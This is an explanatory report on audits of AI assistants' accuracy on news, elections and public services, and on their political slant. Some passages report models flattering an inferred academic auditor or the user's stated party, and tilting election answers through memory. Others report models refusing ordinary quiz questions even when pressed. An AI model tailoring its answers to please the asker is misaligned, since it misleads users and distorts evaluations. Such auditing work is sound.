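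More than 70% of ordinary errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. When it found the right page, it nearly always read it correctly. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79% compared with 89–91% for the other languages, because chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. How accurately an assistant reports the news in a given language seems to depend heavily on how much local reporting its search can find.

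### Google's AI Overviews

More people see Google's summaries than open a chatbot, but auditors have tested them less. The BBC and EBU left the summaries out of their tests because Google often didn't show one for current news questions. The New York Times' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* reports a test that the newspaper commissioned from Oumi, an AI startup. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had moved the summaries from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

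The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to test models. They cover general knowledge, such as the year Bob Marley's house became a museum, so the 91% is only indirect evidence about news.

Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the summaries. The Times reported that correct answers lacked full support 37% of the time in October and 56% in February. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that these are percentages of all the summaries, including the wrong ones, and cover just the 158 searches for which Oumi got usable summaries both times. In the larger February sample of 1,609 summaries, 39% were correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google linked to, and Google may have drawn on text elsewhere,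 so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that about one claim in nine lacked support, whereas Oumi's figure was one in three.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Webb answers the first objection by noting that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a corrected version that Google made, but the second objection remains valid.

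### Repeating false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a narrower test that counts how often leading chatbots repeat ten false claims spreading online. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate across 11 chatbots at just over 28% in January 2026. Since NewsGuard chooses claims that are already fooling people, this figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary answer is false. NewsGuard ran the test again in May but releases the results only to people who fill in a form.

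NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year the chatbots gained web search, and their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, well short of double. If a refusal counts as a failure, as it might for someone who needed the information, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

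From February 2026, reporters at the British charity Full Fact put claims to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. They logged 39 major errors in five months, including several models' verdict that an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window was real. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself once the fact check was online, and others corrected themselves on other claims while citing Full Fact. In those cases the assistants were relaying a fact check that hadn't been published when they were first asked.

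Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. Full Fact had published its fact checks before that retest, so the results can't show what Gemini would have told someone who asked on the first day.

### Judges with a stake

Many of these auditors have an interest in the result. The BBC and EBU used their findings to call for regulators to intervene and for more control over how AI companies use their content. Forum AI evaluates AI as a business, and its founders include former journalists. A newsroom that believes assistants are taking its audience might well rate a clumsy attribution as "significant" when an outsider would not.

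This probably affects the softer criteria most, because whether an answer gave enough context or made SVT sound partisan is a matter of professional taste. It probably has less effect on factual questions, such as whether Pope Francis was alive in late May 2025. The journalists also didn't know which assistant they were marking, so hostility to one company can't explain Gemini's score, although their own organisations checked the ratings.

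The academic test partly checks the broadcasters' results, because nobody at Stanford was defending a broadcaster and a machine marked the multiple-choice answers. Without multiple-choice options, the best systems would have been wrong on about one question in six, close to the 20% of answers that the journalists marked down for accuracy. But the BBC supplied the answer key, so a chatbot lost the point if it used a different figure reported by another outlet. The broadcasters' figure for basic accuracy therefore looks believable for its time, but the 45% deserves more caution.

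### Compared with what

A chatbot's failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the alternatives would score, and so far there is one comparison with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the falsehood. A search failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story. Even by this standard, which was generous to search engines, the chatbots failed less often.

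AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the links did, though Google's did much better than Bing's. The New York Times reported one such failure, in which a Toronto man searched for when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google's summary said there were no credible reports of the death, but just below it was a Daily Mail headline about "Hulk Hogan's Death".

No comparable test exists for news reports. The BBC and EBU acknowledge that all media organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors they looked for, and argue that newsrooms have procedures for correcting them. That is a good argument about accountability, but it doesn't show how often newspapers would fail the same test. Raters might have marked WSOC-TV's story about voter registration, which left out the photo ID, as having a significant issue with context. An auditor could measure the failure rate by mixing published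 news stories with chatbot answers, removing the names and giving them all to the same raters.

The results also go out of date quickly. The broadcasters tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default before the report came out, and Gemini running 2.5 Flash. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have also released newer models than those in the Stanford test. Together, the audits suggest that newer models make fewer plain errors, so the older failure rates are probably too high for today's products. But newer models still depend on retrieval, and they can't report a death toll that no newsroom has established.

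## Tests of how accurately assistants answer questions about voting and public services

Auditors have reported failure rates from 0% to 90% for chatbots' answers to election questions, mostly because they disagree about what counts as a failure. They disagree even though voting questions should be easier to grade than news summaries, since a state has one registration deadline and publishes it. Journalists who grade a chatbot's account of the news often have to decide how much context a story needed.

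### The first tests

In January 2024 a group that included election officials put voters' questions to five AI models and rated about half of the answers inaccurate, according to AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). Four of the five models gave answers stating that Nevadans couldn't register to vote in the last weeks before an election, but Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019 (Associated Press in Fortune, 2024).

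The testers used the models' APIs, which let developers build the models into their own products. A Meta spokesperson told Proof News, a news site, that this made the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would not ask it election questions. The testers accepted that the public chatbots might answer differently, but they expected voters to use the same models through other companies' apps, often without knowing it. Auditors still face this objection because an API lets them ask thousands of questions quickly but may lack safeguards that a company adds to its own app.

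Chatbots also did poorly in other early tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked chatbots about voting with a disability. More than a third of the answers contained false information, such as wrong registration deadlines, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* tested chatbots before state elections in 2024. The work led to much more reliable safeguards against election misinformation in the German version of Microsoft Copilot.

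### Audits before the 2026 midterms

Today's assistants usually search the web before they answer, and they make fewer plain mistakes than earlier ones. In autumn 2025, States United researchers collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in six states, asking how to register and when the primary and general elections were. They checked the answers against official state sites and found a factual error in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they collected another 402 answers in three of the states, using a longer list of questions, and found no errors.

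The states and questions changed between the two rounds, which may explain some of the drop in errors. Many of Google's answers in the second round were also just lists of links, with no sentences that could be wrong. But ChatGPT still wrote full answers and its errors disappeared too, so most of the improvement is probably real.

States United scored omissions separately. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers when asked who was running for governor. Most of its answers also failed to mention the state's election website. States United considers mentioning the website the most important measure of whether an answer helps a voter. An answer could contain no false statements and still not tell a voter who was running or where to check.

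De la Fuente and colleagues counted omissions as failures from the start. Their June test covered ten states, including North Carolina, and collected 900 answers to ordinary voter questions in English and another 900 in Spanish. Before marking, they wrote out everything a voter would need to know to act on each question, using official sources. Seven analysts then sorted the answers. In English, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were right at the core but left out something that could trip up a voter, such as a deadline. Six percent gave rules or dates that had since changed, and 6% were wrong in some other way. (These add up to 99% because of rounding.)

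An auditor who counted only the last group would report an error rate of 6%. Adding the outdated answers would raise it to 12%, and adding the incomplete ones, to 29%. A headline writer could truthfully use the same 900 answers to call the assistants 94% accurate or to say that they fail more than a quarter of the time.

Outdated and inaccurate answers both lead voters to the wrong action, so the difference hardly matters to them, and 12% is a better measure of the error rate than 6%. Omissions are harder to judge because leaving out the photo ID requirement could cause someone a wasted trip, while leaving out a third way to register probably does no harm.

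*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a much larger study, covering 63 close races, that Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned. The researchers collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products to questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar rate of outdated or inaccurate answers, 12%, but treated all of them as potentially misleading.

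Kevin Greene, an information integrity researcher at Princeton University, also tested chatbots and Google's summaries on the logistics of voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that the answers were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though some models refused to answer.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, got much worse figures because it tested chatbots on conspiracy theories about elections. For *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, it put these theories to six chatbots. Hendrix (2026) discussed the results with Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. A third of the responses had a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. So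 about one in six had citation problems but no factual errors. Rebuttals also run longer than answers about dates, which leaves more room for errors.

The table puts these results in order, along with Forum AI's figure for election answers.

| Auditor | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Any checkable claim was wrong | 0% |
| Greene, in Bode and Groome | The answer was inaccurate | about 5–8% |
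| Gardner, October 2026 | The answer could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, English | Inaccurate | 6% |
| The same answers | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | Factual error | about 33% |
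| The same answers | Factual error or bad citation | about 50% |
| States United, ChatGPT, early 2026 | No mention of the state election site | 60.6% |
| Forum AI, spring 2026 | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source | 90% |

Different definitions of failure don't fully explain why the studies' results differ. States United and de la Fuente's team both counted outdated rules as errors, but States United found none, while de la Fuente's team found outdated rules or plain inaccuracies in 12% of answers. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. States United mostly asked about things that every voter guide covers. De la Fuente's team wrote eight questions for each state about its unusual or recently changed rules, and chose states partly because their rules were changing. The team says its results describe these harder conditions, not the country as a whole.

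Averages also hide large differences between products. In the June test, GPT-5.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave accurate and complete English answers 89% of the time and Gemini 84%, while the other four assistants scored between 61% and 66%. In Gardner's October sample, Claude was wrong or outdated on a third of voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. Because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot in the United States, an average that weights products equally makes the typical user's answers look worse than they are.

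### Rules that change and differ by place

The worst answers in the June test concerned rules that a court or legislature had recently changed. Arizona lets voters fix, or "cure", a mail ballot when officials can't match the signature. In elections with a federal race, voters used to have five business days after Election Day to do this, but a temporary law changed the limit to five calendar days for elections through 2026. For the 3 November election, this moved the deadline from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. Every assistant except Gemini gave the old deadline, so a voter who trusted one of them could have turned up two days late.

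Some outdated answers do less damage. For Pennsylvania, every assistant answered in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled otherwise in 2025. The old rule does no harm to a voter who dates the envelope correctly, but one who remembers the missing date too late may give up, wrongly thinking the ballot won't count. According to several answers about Minnesota, the witness for an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Any adult US citizen has been able to serve as a witness since a change in 2024, so a voter following the old rule might waste time looking for one who fits it.

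When a rule changes, years of news stories, voter guides and government PDFs may still describe the old one, while the new one may appear only in one statute and one updated page. An assistant that searches the web may find both and have to work out which applies. De la Fuente and colleagues advise officials to look for outdated pages and old PDFs on their own sites, since assistants may be reading them.

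Better models can't fix all of the assistants' errors. In Arizona no assistant scored above 70%, and the gap between the best and worst was only 23 points. De la Fuente and colleagues think the assistants there all lacked current information that they could easily find. In Ohio the best assistant scored 83% and the worst 30%, which suggests that the models differed in how well they handled the same material. Ohio's rules have many conditions, and the assistants often left out important details, such as which polling place voters should use if they move and miss the deadline for updating their address.

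Answers also depend on how a voter asks the question. Utah asks people to write four identifying digits on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail to which the rule was relevant. Only 9 of those 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of the 9 explained the signature check. Voters who have never heard of the rule need the explanation more than those who already know about it, but they will probably ask the broader kind of question.

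Candidate lists change even faster than rules. When States United ran its second round, Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor and filing was still open. Every written answer about that race left someone out, compared with 77.8% in Michigan and 44.4% in Pennsylvania. ChatGPT's answers about governors' races averaged more than five Wikipedia links per answer, and the answers on candidates hardly ever linked to a state election site. States United ran these questions only a few times in each state, so the exact percentages mean little, but it is clear enough why the answers missed candidates, since a volunteer-edited page and an occasional web search can't keep up with a list that changes every few days.

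De la Fuente and colleagues found that assistants often gave firm answers when the right answer depended on circumstances or had recently changed. The assistants could have added a one-sentence caveat, such as "This deadline may have changed, so check with your county."

### The gap between English and Spanish

Every assistant in the June test did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped only 7 percentage points, while Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 61% to 38%. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from omissions. The Spanish answers were no shorter, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of ID or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm the voter is eligible. On one of the simplest questions, whether people can vote by mail in a given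 state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, 35 points below the English ones.

*Latino voters say they're being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish* (Salomon and Burke, October 2024) reported that AI models were producing false claims about voting rights in Spanish. Proof News ran its own Spanish test that year, described in *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*. In response, Mistral said that its model "masters" Spanish, and Meta again said that its model was an ingredient for developers and not something people should use directly.

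Two years later, Gardner's study put four of its questions in Spanish for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On the voting questions, assistants returned a refusal, an error or a blank instead of an answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so voters who click through to check an answer will usually land on a page in English. Assistants also often have to translate English pages as they answer, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translation blurred distinctions such as the one between a polling place and a county election office.

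A shortage of translated pages can't be the whole explanation, though. Greene also tested Chinese, and the models were consistently less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. American election offices probably publish less in Chinese than in Spanish, so if translated pages mattered most, the models should have been least accurate in Chinese.

### False claims about fraud

Assistants do much better when users present them with false stories about election fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a Brennan Center study run between February and August 2026. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, asked questions like those they had found on X, and kept arguing after the chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, whether about rigged machines, mass voter fraud or fake ballots arriving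 after the polls closed. They often praised the user's patriotism before explaining what investigators had found. Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to flatter users and end up agreeing with them.

De la Fuente and colleagues got a similar result without arguing with the assistants. They wrote five leading questions per state based on recurring false or misleading claims. The assistants refuted the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed them in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the remaining answers hedged. Muse Spark and Gemini each hedged on about a fifth of the English questions, and no other assistant did so on more than 4%. Another AI model graded the answers, and analysts who checked a 5% sample agreed with its grades at least 92% of the time.

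Hedging is sometimes justified. Five of the six assistants failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. But the state's election board threw out the result of a 2018 congressional race because a political operative's workers had illegally handled absentee ballots. An assistant that flatly denied the problem would have been wrong about that race, even if the question exaggerated the current problem.

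The assistants are probably good at this because journalists, courts and election officials have spent years rebutting the same few claims, so there is plenty of good text to draw on. Much of it comes from journalists. When the researchers in Gardner's study asked about attacks on candidates, local news's share of citations rose to 31%, while that of reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Norden expects future conspiracy theories to repeat familiar themes, which would help the chatbots. However, a new story about a particular person has no rebuttals yet. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. In Britain,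 Full Fact's reporters found that models got new claims wrong until someone published a fact check.

Brennan Center researchers also showed chatbots AI-generated images that seemed to support election conspiracies. All the chatbots were bad at identifying the images as fake, even when the same chatbot had made them. Some wrongly said that an image showed a real event or credited it to a real photographer. So a chatbot will probably give a sound answer when a voter asks whether ballot boxes are often stuffed, but it may say that a fake photograph of a stuffed ballot box is genuine.

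Many of the broken links in the chatbots' rebuttals led to pages from the Justice Department and the federal government's main cybersecurity agency. Norden says many were dead because the Trump administration had taken the pages down. The chatbots were still repeating what those agencies used to say about election security. Norden doesn't know what assistants will do if such an agency starts publishing false information about elections. In that case, an instruction to trust government sites would do harm.

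### What the companies did

Google changed its product the most, switching from summaries to bare links on election questions in February 2026. In the States United data, the summaries averaged 224.5 words and 3.7 links, and the new responses averaged 9 words and 9.6 links. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries. Summaries on election questions returned on a few days in February, so Google was apparently still adjusting the change.

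States United regards the change as a loss for voters because the list of links didn't tell them which to trust. But the list may also have kept some voters from believing a wrong summary, such as one that misstated a deadline. States United didn't follow voters to see whether this happened more often than clicking on a poor source.

Google's reasons for the change are unclear. When the researchers asked Google's AI search about it, its answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making it easier to make money from AI search. States United takes the last reason seriously, but the answer is weak evidence because a search assistant has no special knowledge of its maker's decisions. The change also kept the researchers from testing whether Google tailors its summaries to a user's browsing history. They had set up an account with a history of visiting sites that question election results,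 but all 79 responses to that account contained only links.

The switch wasn't permanent or complete. Gardner's researchers collected answers from Google's summaries in the months before the election, and Greene found that whether Google offered a summary for an election question depended on the language of the question.

Anthropic and OpenAI worked with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that maintains voting information for each state and locality. OpenAI also made an arrangement with the Associated Press, whose vote counts many American newsrooms use. When someone asks Claude about an election, a banner directs them to TurboVote, the nonprofit's voter service. The banner is separate from the written answer, so it's right even when the answer is wrong, and States United recommends the design to other companies for that reason. An audit that scores only the text gives no credit for the banner,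 so Claude's users may be a little better served than its scores suggest. But a voter who gets a confident and complete-looking answer has little reason to click on a banner.

It's hard to tell how well these measures worked in November. De la Fuente and colleagues tested in June and warn that their results may not fully reflect the partnerships. Gardner's October sample was late enough to reflect them, and Gardner still found Claude wrong or outdated on a third of voting questions and ChatGPT on a tenth. Neither study tested the same product with and without the partner's information, which would be needed to measure the effect. Gardner promised a final report with data up to Election Day.

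The number of people affected was probably modest. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, about one adult in 200 would have seen one. This estimate leaves out people who read a summary in their search results and includes many who asked only about candidates. None of the audits followed voters, so they can't show how many people acted on a wrong answer or would have found the right one elsewhere.

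Companies also tend to do this work only before national elections. De la Fuente and colleagues note that primaries, local contests and off-year elections get less attention, although their rules are just as local and their coverage is thinner. At a workshop described by Bode and Groome, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that AI companies and election officials barely communicate. Officials who find a wrong deadline in an assistant's answer often have no obvious person to report it to.

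### Chatbots that governments run

Assistants probably answer questions about elections more accurately than other civic questions. De la Fuente and colleagues note that assistants can draw on laws, official guidance, voter guides and news coverage about elections, while less visible public processes get far less of each. Answers about how to appeal a benefits decision or license a food cart may be worse than answers about when to vote, but no set of audits comparable to those on elections has tested this.

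Some governments have built chatbots to answer questions about public services. New York City launched one on its MyCity website in 2023 to help business owners follow the rules. Reporters at The Markup, a news site, tested it in March 2024 and found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shopkeepers they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. The chatbot stayed online with warnings that it could be wrong. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he planned to shut it down to save money.

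The British government moved more slowly. Its Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the government's website and tested it with a limited group of invited users. Most found it useful, but in January 2024 the service concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a government site, and it ran more trials instead of opening the chatbot to everyone. Some users had played down the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. As in the Yale experiment, a trusted name made the text easier to believe, so an official chatbot that was only as accurate as ChatGPT would do more harm.

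Developers usually try to make such tools safer by limiting them to vetted sources, as the Icelandic team did with its archive. A Stanford team built a voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and tested it during the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since people who need a voter guide are unlikely to catch its mistakes. The team has since planned a better test, an audit comparing an assistant limited to vetted data, including data from Democracy Works, with leading general-purpose models. If the limited assistant doesn't perform clearly better, an election office would do better to spend its money on keeping its own web pages current, because other assistants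 use those pages too.

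## Measurements of political slant

Political slant is a systematic tilt of answers towards one side of a political dispute, as measured by a stated method. When voters ask an assistant whether tariffs have hurt the country or which candidate to choose, its answer can favour one side without containing a false statement. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can't catch this bias by checking claims, as they can with invented ones.

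Researchers measure slant in four ways. They score a model's answers to a political quiz, compare its answers with the positions and votes of real parties, ask people to rate its answers for bias, or count the left-wing and right-wing arguments in its answers. These methods often give different results for the same model.

### Quizzes

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots in late 2025 using two quizzes designed for people. The Political Compass Test asks how strongly people agree with 62 statements and scores their answers on economic and social scales. Pew's Political Typology Quiz uses 16 questions to place people on a spectrum from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

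Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered scored left of centre. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, yet its answers to Pew's quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative, gave conservative answers to almost every question, but it changed its answers to 42.5% of the questions over three attempts.

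Gemini refused every question and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many, even though the researchers repeated the demand for an answer up to five times. Quiz scores therefore describe the answers models give when a researcher insists, which few users do.

The scores also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, which Democrats and Republicans had already answered. All six models leaned left. On 500 questions that divide the parties most, their answers were closer to the Democrats' 70–77% of the time. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered that share to 14–43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat instead raised it to 85–93%.

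When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. The models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which one that person wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean comes from models flattering an imagined academic. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. Introducing the asker as a university researcher barely changed the scores, which fits their explanation, but the same result would occur if models leaned left by default and shifted only for people who announced their politics.

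People rarely state their politics to ChatGPT, but it can remember earlier conversations. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 users just before the midterms, in five states with competitive Senate races. ChatGPT answered the same election questions on each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which ones used memory.

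With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point, which is far less than the swings Törnberg and Schimmel produced. Individual answers sometimes moved much further. For example, the answer to one Michigan Democrat went from 0 without memory to −3 with it and recommended the Democratic candidate. Such endorsements appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These preliminary results suggest that audits through developer interfaces, which have no memory of the user, miss a small tilt towards the user's side.

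### Party positions and real votes

Comparing a model with actual parties avoids the need to define left and right in the abstract. Before the 2025 German federal election, Exler and colleagues asked several models the questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties. The models matched left-leaning parties best, and this tendency was strongest in the larger models. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) asked models how they would vote on motions that parliaments had already decided.

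Researchers in Sweden studied writing tasks instead, since people often ask assistants for help with opinion pieces or social media posts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 issues. The researchers compared each text's stance with the parties' positions in that autumn's Swedish election. The models usually landed near the political middle and favoured no single party. Grok was the exception, mainly on migration, crime and gender.

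*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these methods agree. Swiss citizens vote on federal referendums several times a year and receive an official booklet about each proposal. Barmettler gave nine leading models text from the booklets for 48 proposals and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models. Barmettler also gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice tool, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament.

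On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP. The eight models favoured the Social Democrats over Die Mitte by 4 percentage points on Smartvote, but favoured Die Mitte by 22 points on the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict which way it leaned on the referendums, although eight models are too few for a strong test.

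Barmettler's main explanation is that a questionnaire invites agreement with a goal, while a referendum proposes a specific law with costs. Left-wing parties also recommend change more often. Suppose a left-wing party recommends yes on 14 of 20 proposals and a centre party on 8. A model that always votes no will agree with the left-wing party on 6 proposals and with the centre party on 12, so its aversion to change will make it look centrist even if it has no view about left and right.

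Two models fit this explanation almost exactly. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected conservative proposals about as often as progressive ones. The explanation fits GPT-5.4 and Claude less well, because each voted yes on about half. GPT-5.4 also matched the actual result in 47 of 48 referendums, so it may have read the results in training. A model that remembered the results would look centrist too if centre parties are usually on the winning side. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but for some models there were only eight such votes.

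The distinction between principles and laws is a matter of degree, since Smartvote asks about measures as specific as a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. But a model's political slant on a questionnaire doesn't show how it will judge a particular law.

The language of the prompt also affects the answers. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh versions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean left most strongly in English and often give more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian.

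A moderate average can also conceal strong views. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills considered by the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer questions from a large voter survey. Many models looked moderate overall only because their left-wing and right-wing positions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. The average is therefore of little use to someone asking about a single issue.

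### Readers' ratings and counts of arguments

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents saw the answers in pairs and made 180,126 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, a view many Democrats shared. They saw one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

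Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* adds that respondents rated Grok the most left-slanted major model and that only Gemini had no noticeable lean. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers without a slant highest in quality. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent, readers saw less slant, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could use such ratings to build models that more people trust.

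Ratings measure perceived slant. A reader who has never heard the best argument against a policy won't notice when an answer leaves it out, and a reader who dislikes a true statement may call it biased. The researchers reduced the second problem by choosing questions about values that facts alone can't settle, such as whether to abolish the death penalty.

For the Washington Post, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put questions from the Westwood study to six models and marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the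 left-only share for the other four models as 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya, however, had appeared firmly conservative on the Brookings quizzes.

The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the results. A critic reran the test on two of the models, using AI graders, and found that the instructions had a large effect.

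| Test conditions | GPT-5.5: left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8: left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, rerun | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The "fringe" questions were those where few people in a party hold the position the test assigns to it. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for doing so, which the test counted as balance.

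In the rerun, the critic's graders looked for any preference, including in answers that covered both sides. They still found at least a slight leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the mainstream questions and 29.5% of Claude's. The word limit exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but it didn't cause the lean.

### Advice on whom to vote for

Assistants usually decline to name a candidate, although Claude recommended Karen Bass to a voter in Los Angeles. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), in October 2026 the design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, through their developer interfaces, to name one candidate in each midterm race without hedging.

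The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result. According to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report, each model gave 1,437 responses, three for each of 479 races. Grok named a Republican in 952 and GPT named a Democrat in 1,082. Those are 92% and 97% of the responses that named a major-party candidate, but only 66% and 75% of all responses, because both models often refused. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, so the test is better evidence of which way the models lean when pressed than of what voters receive.

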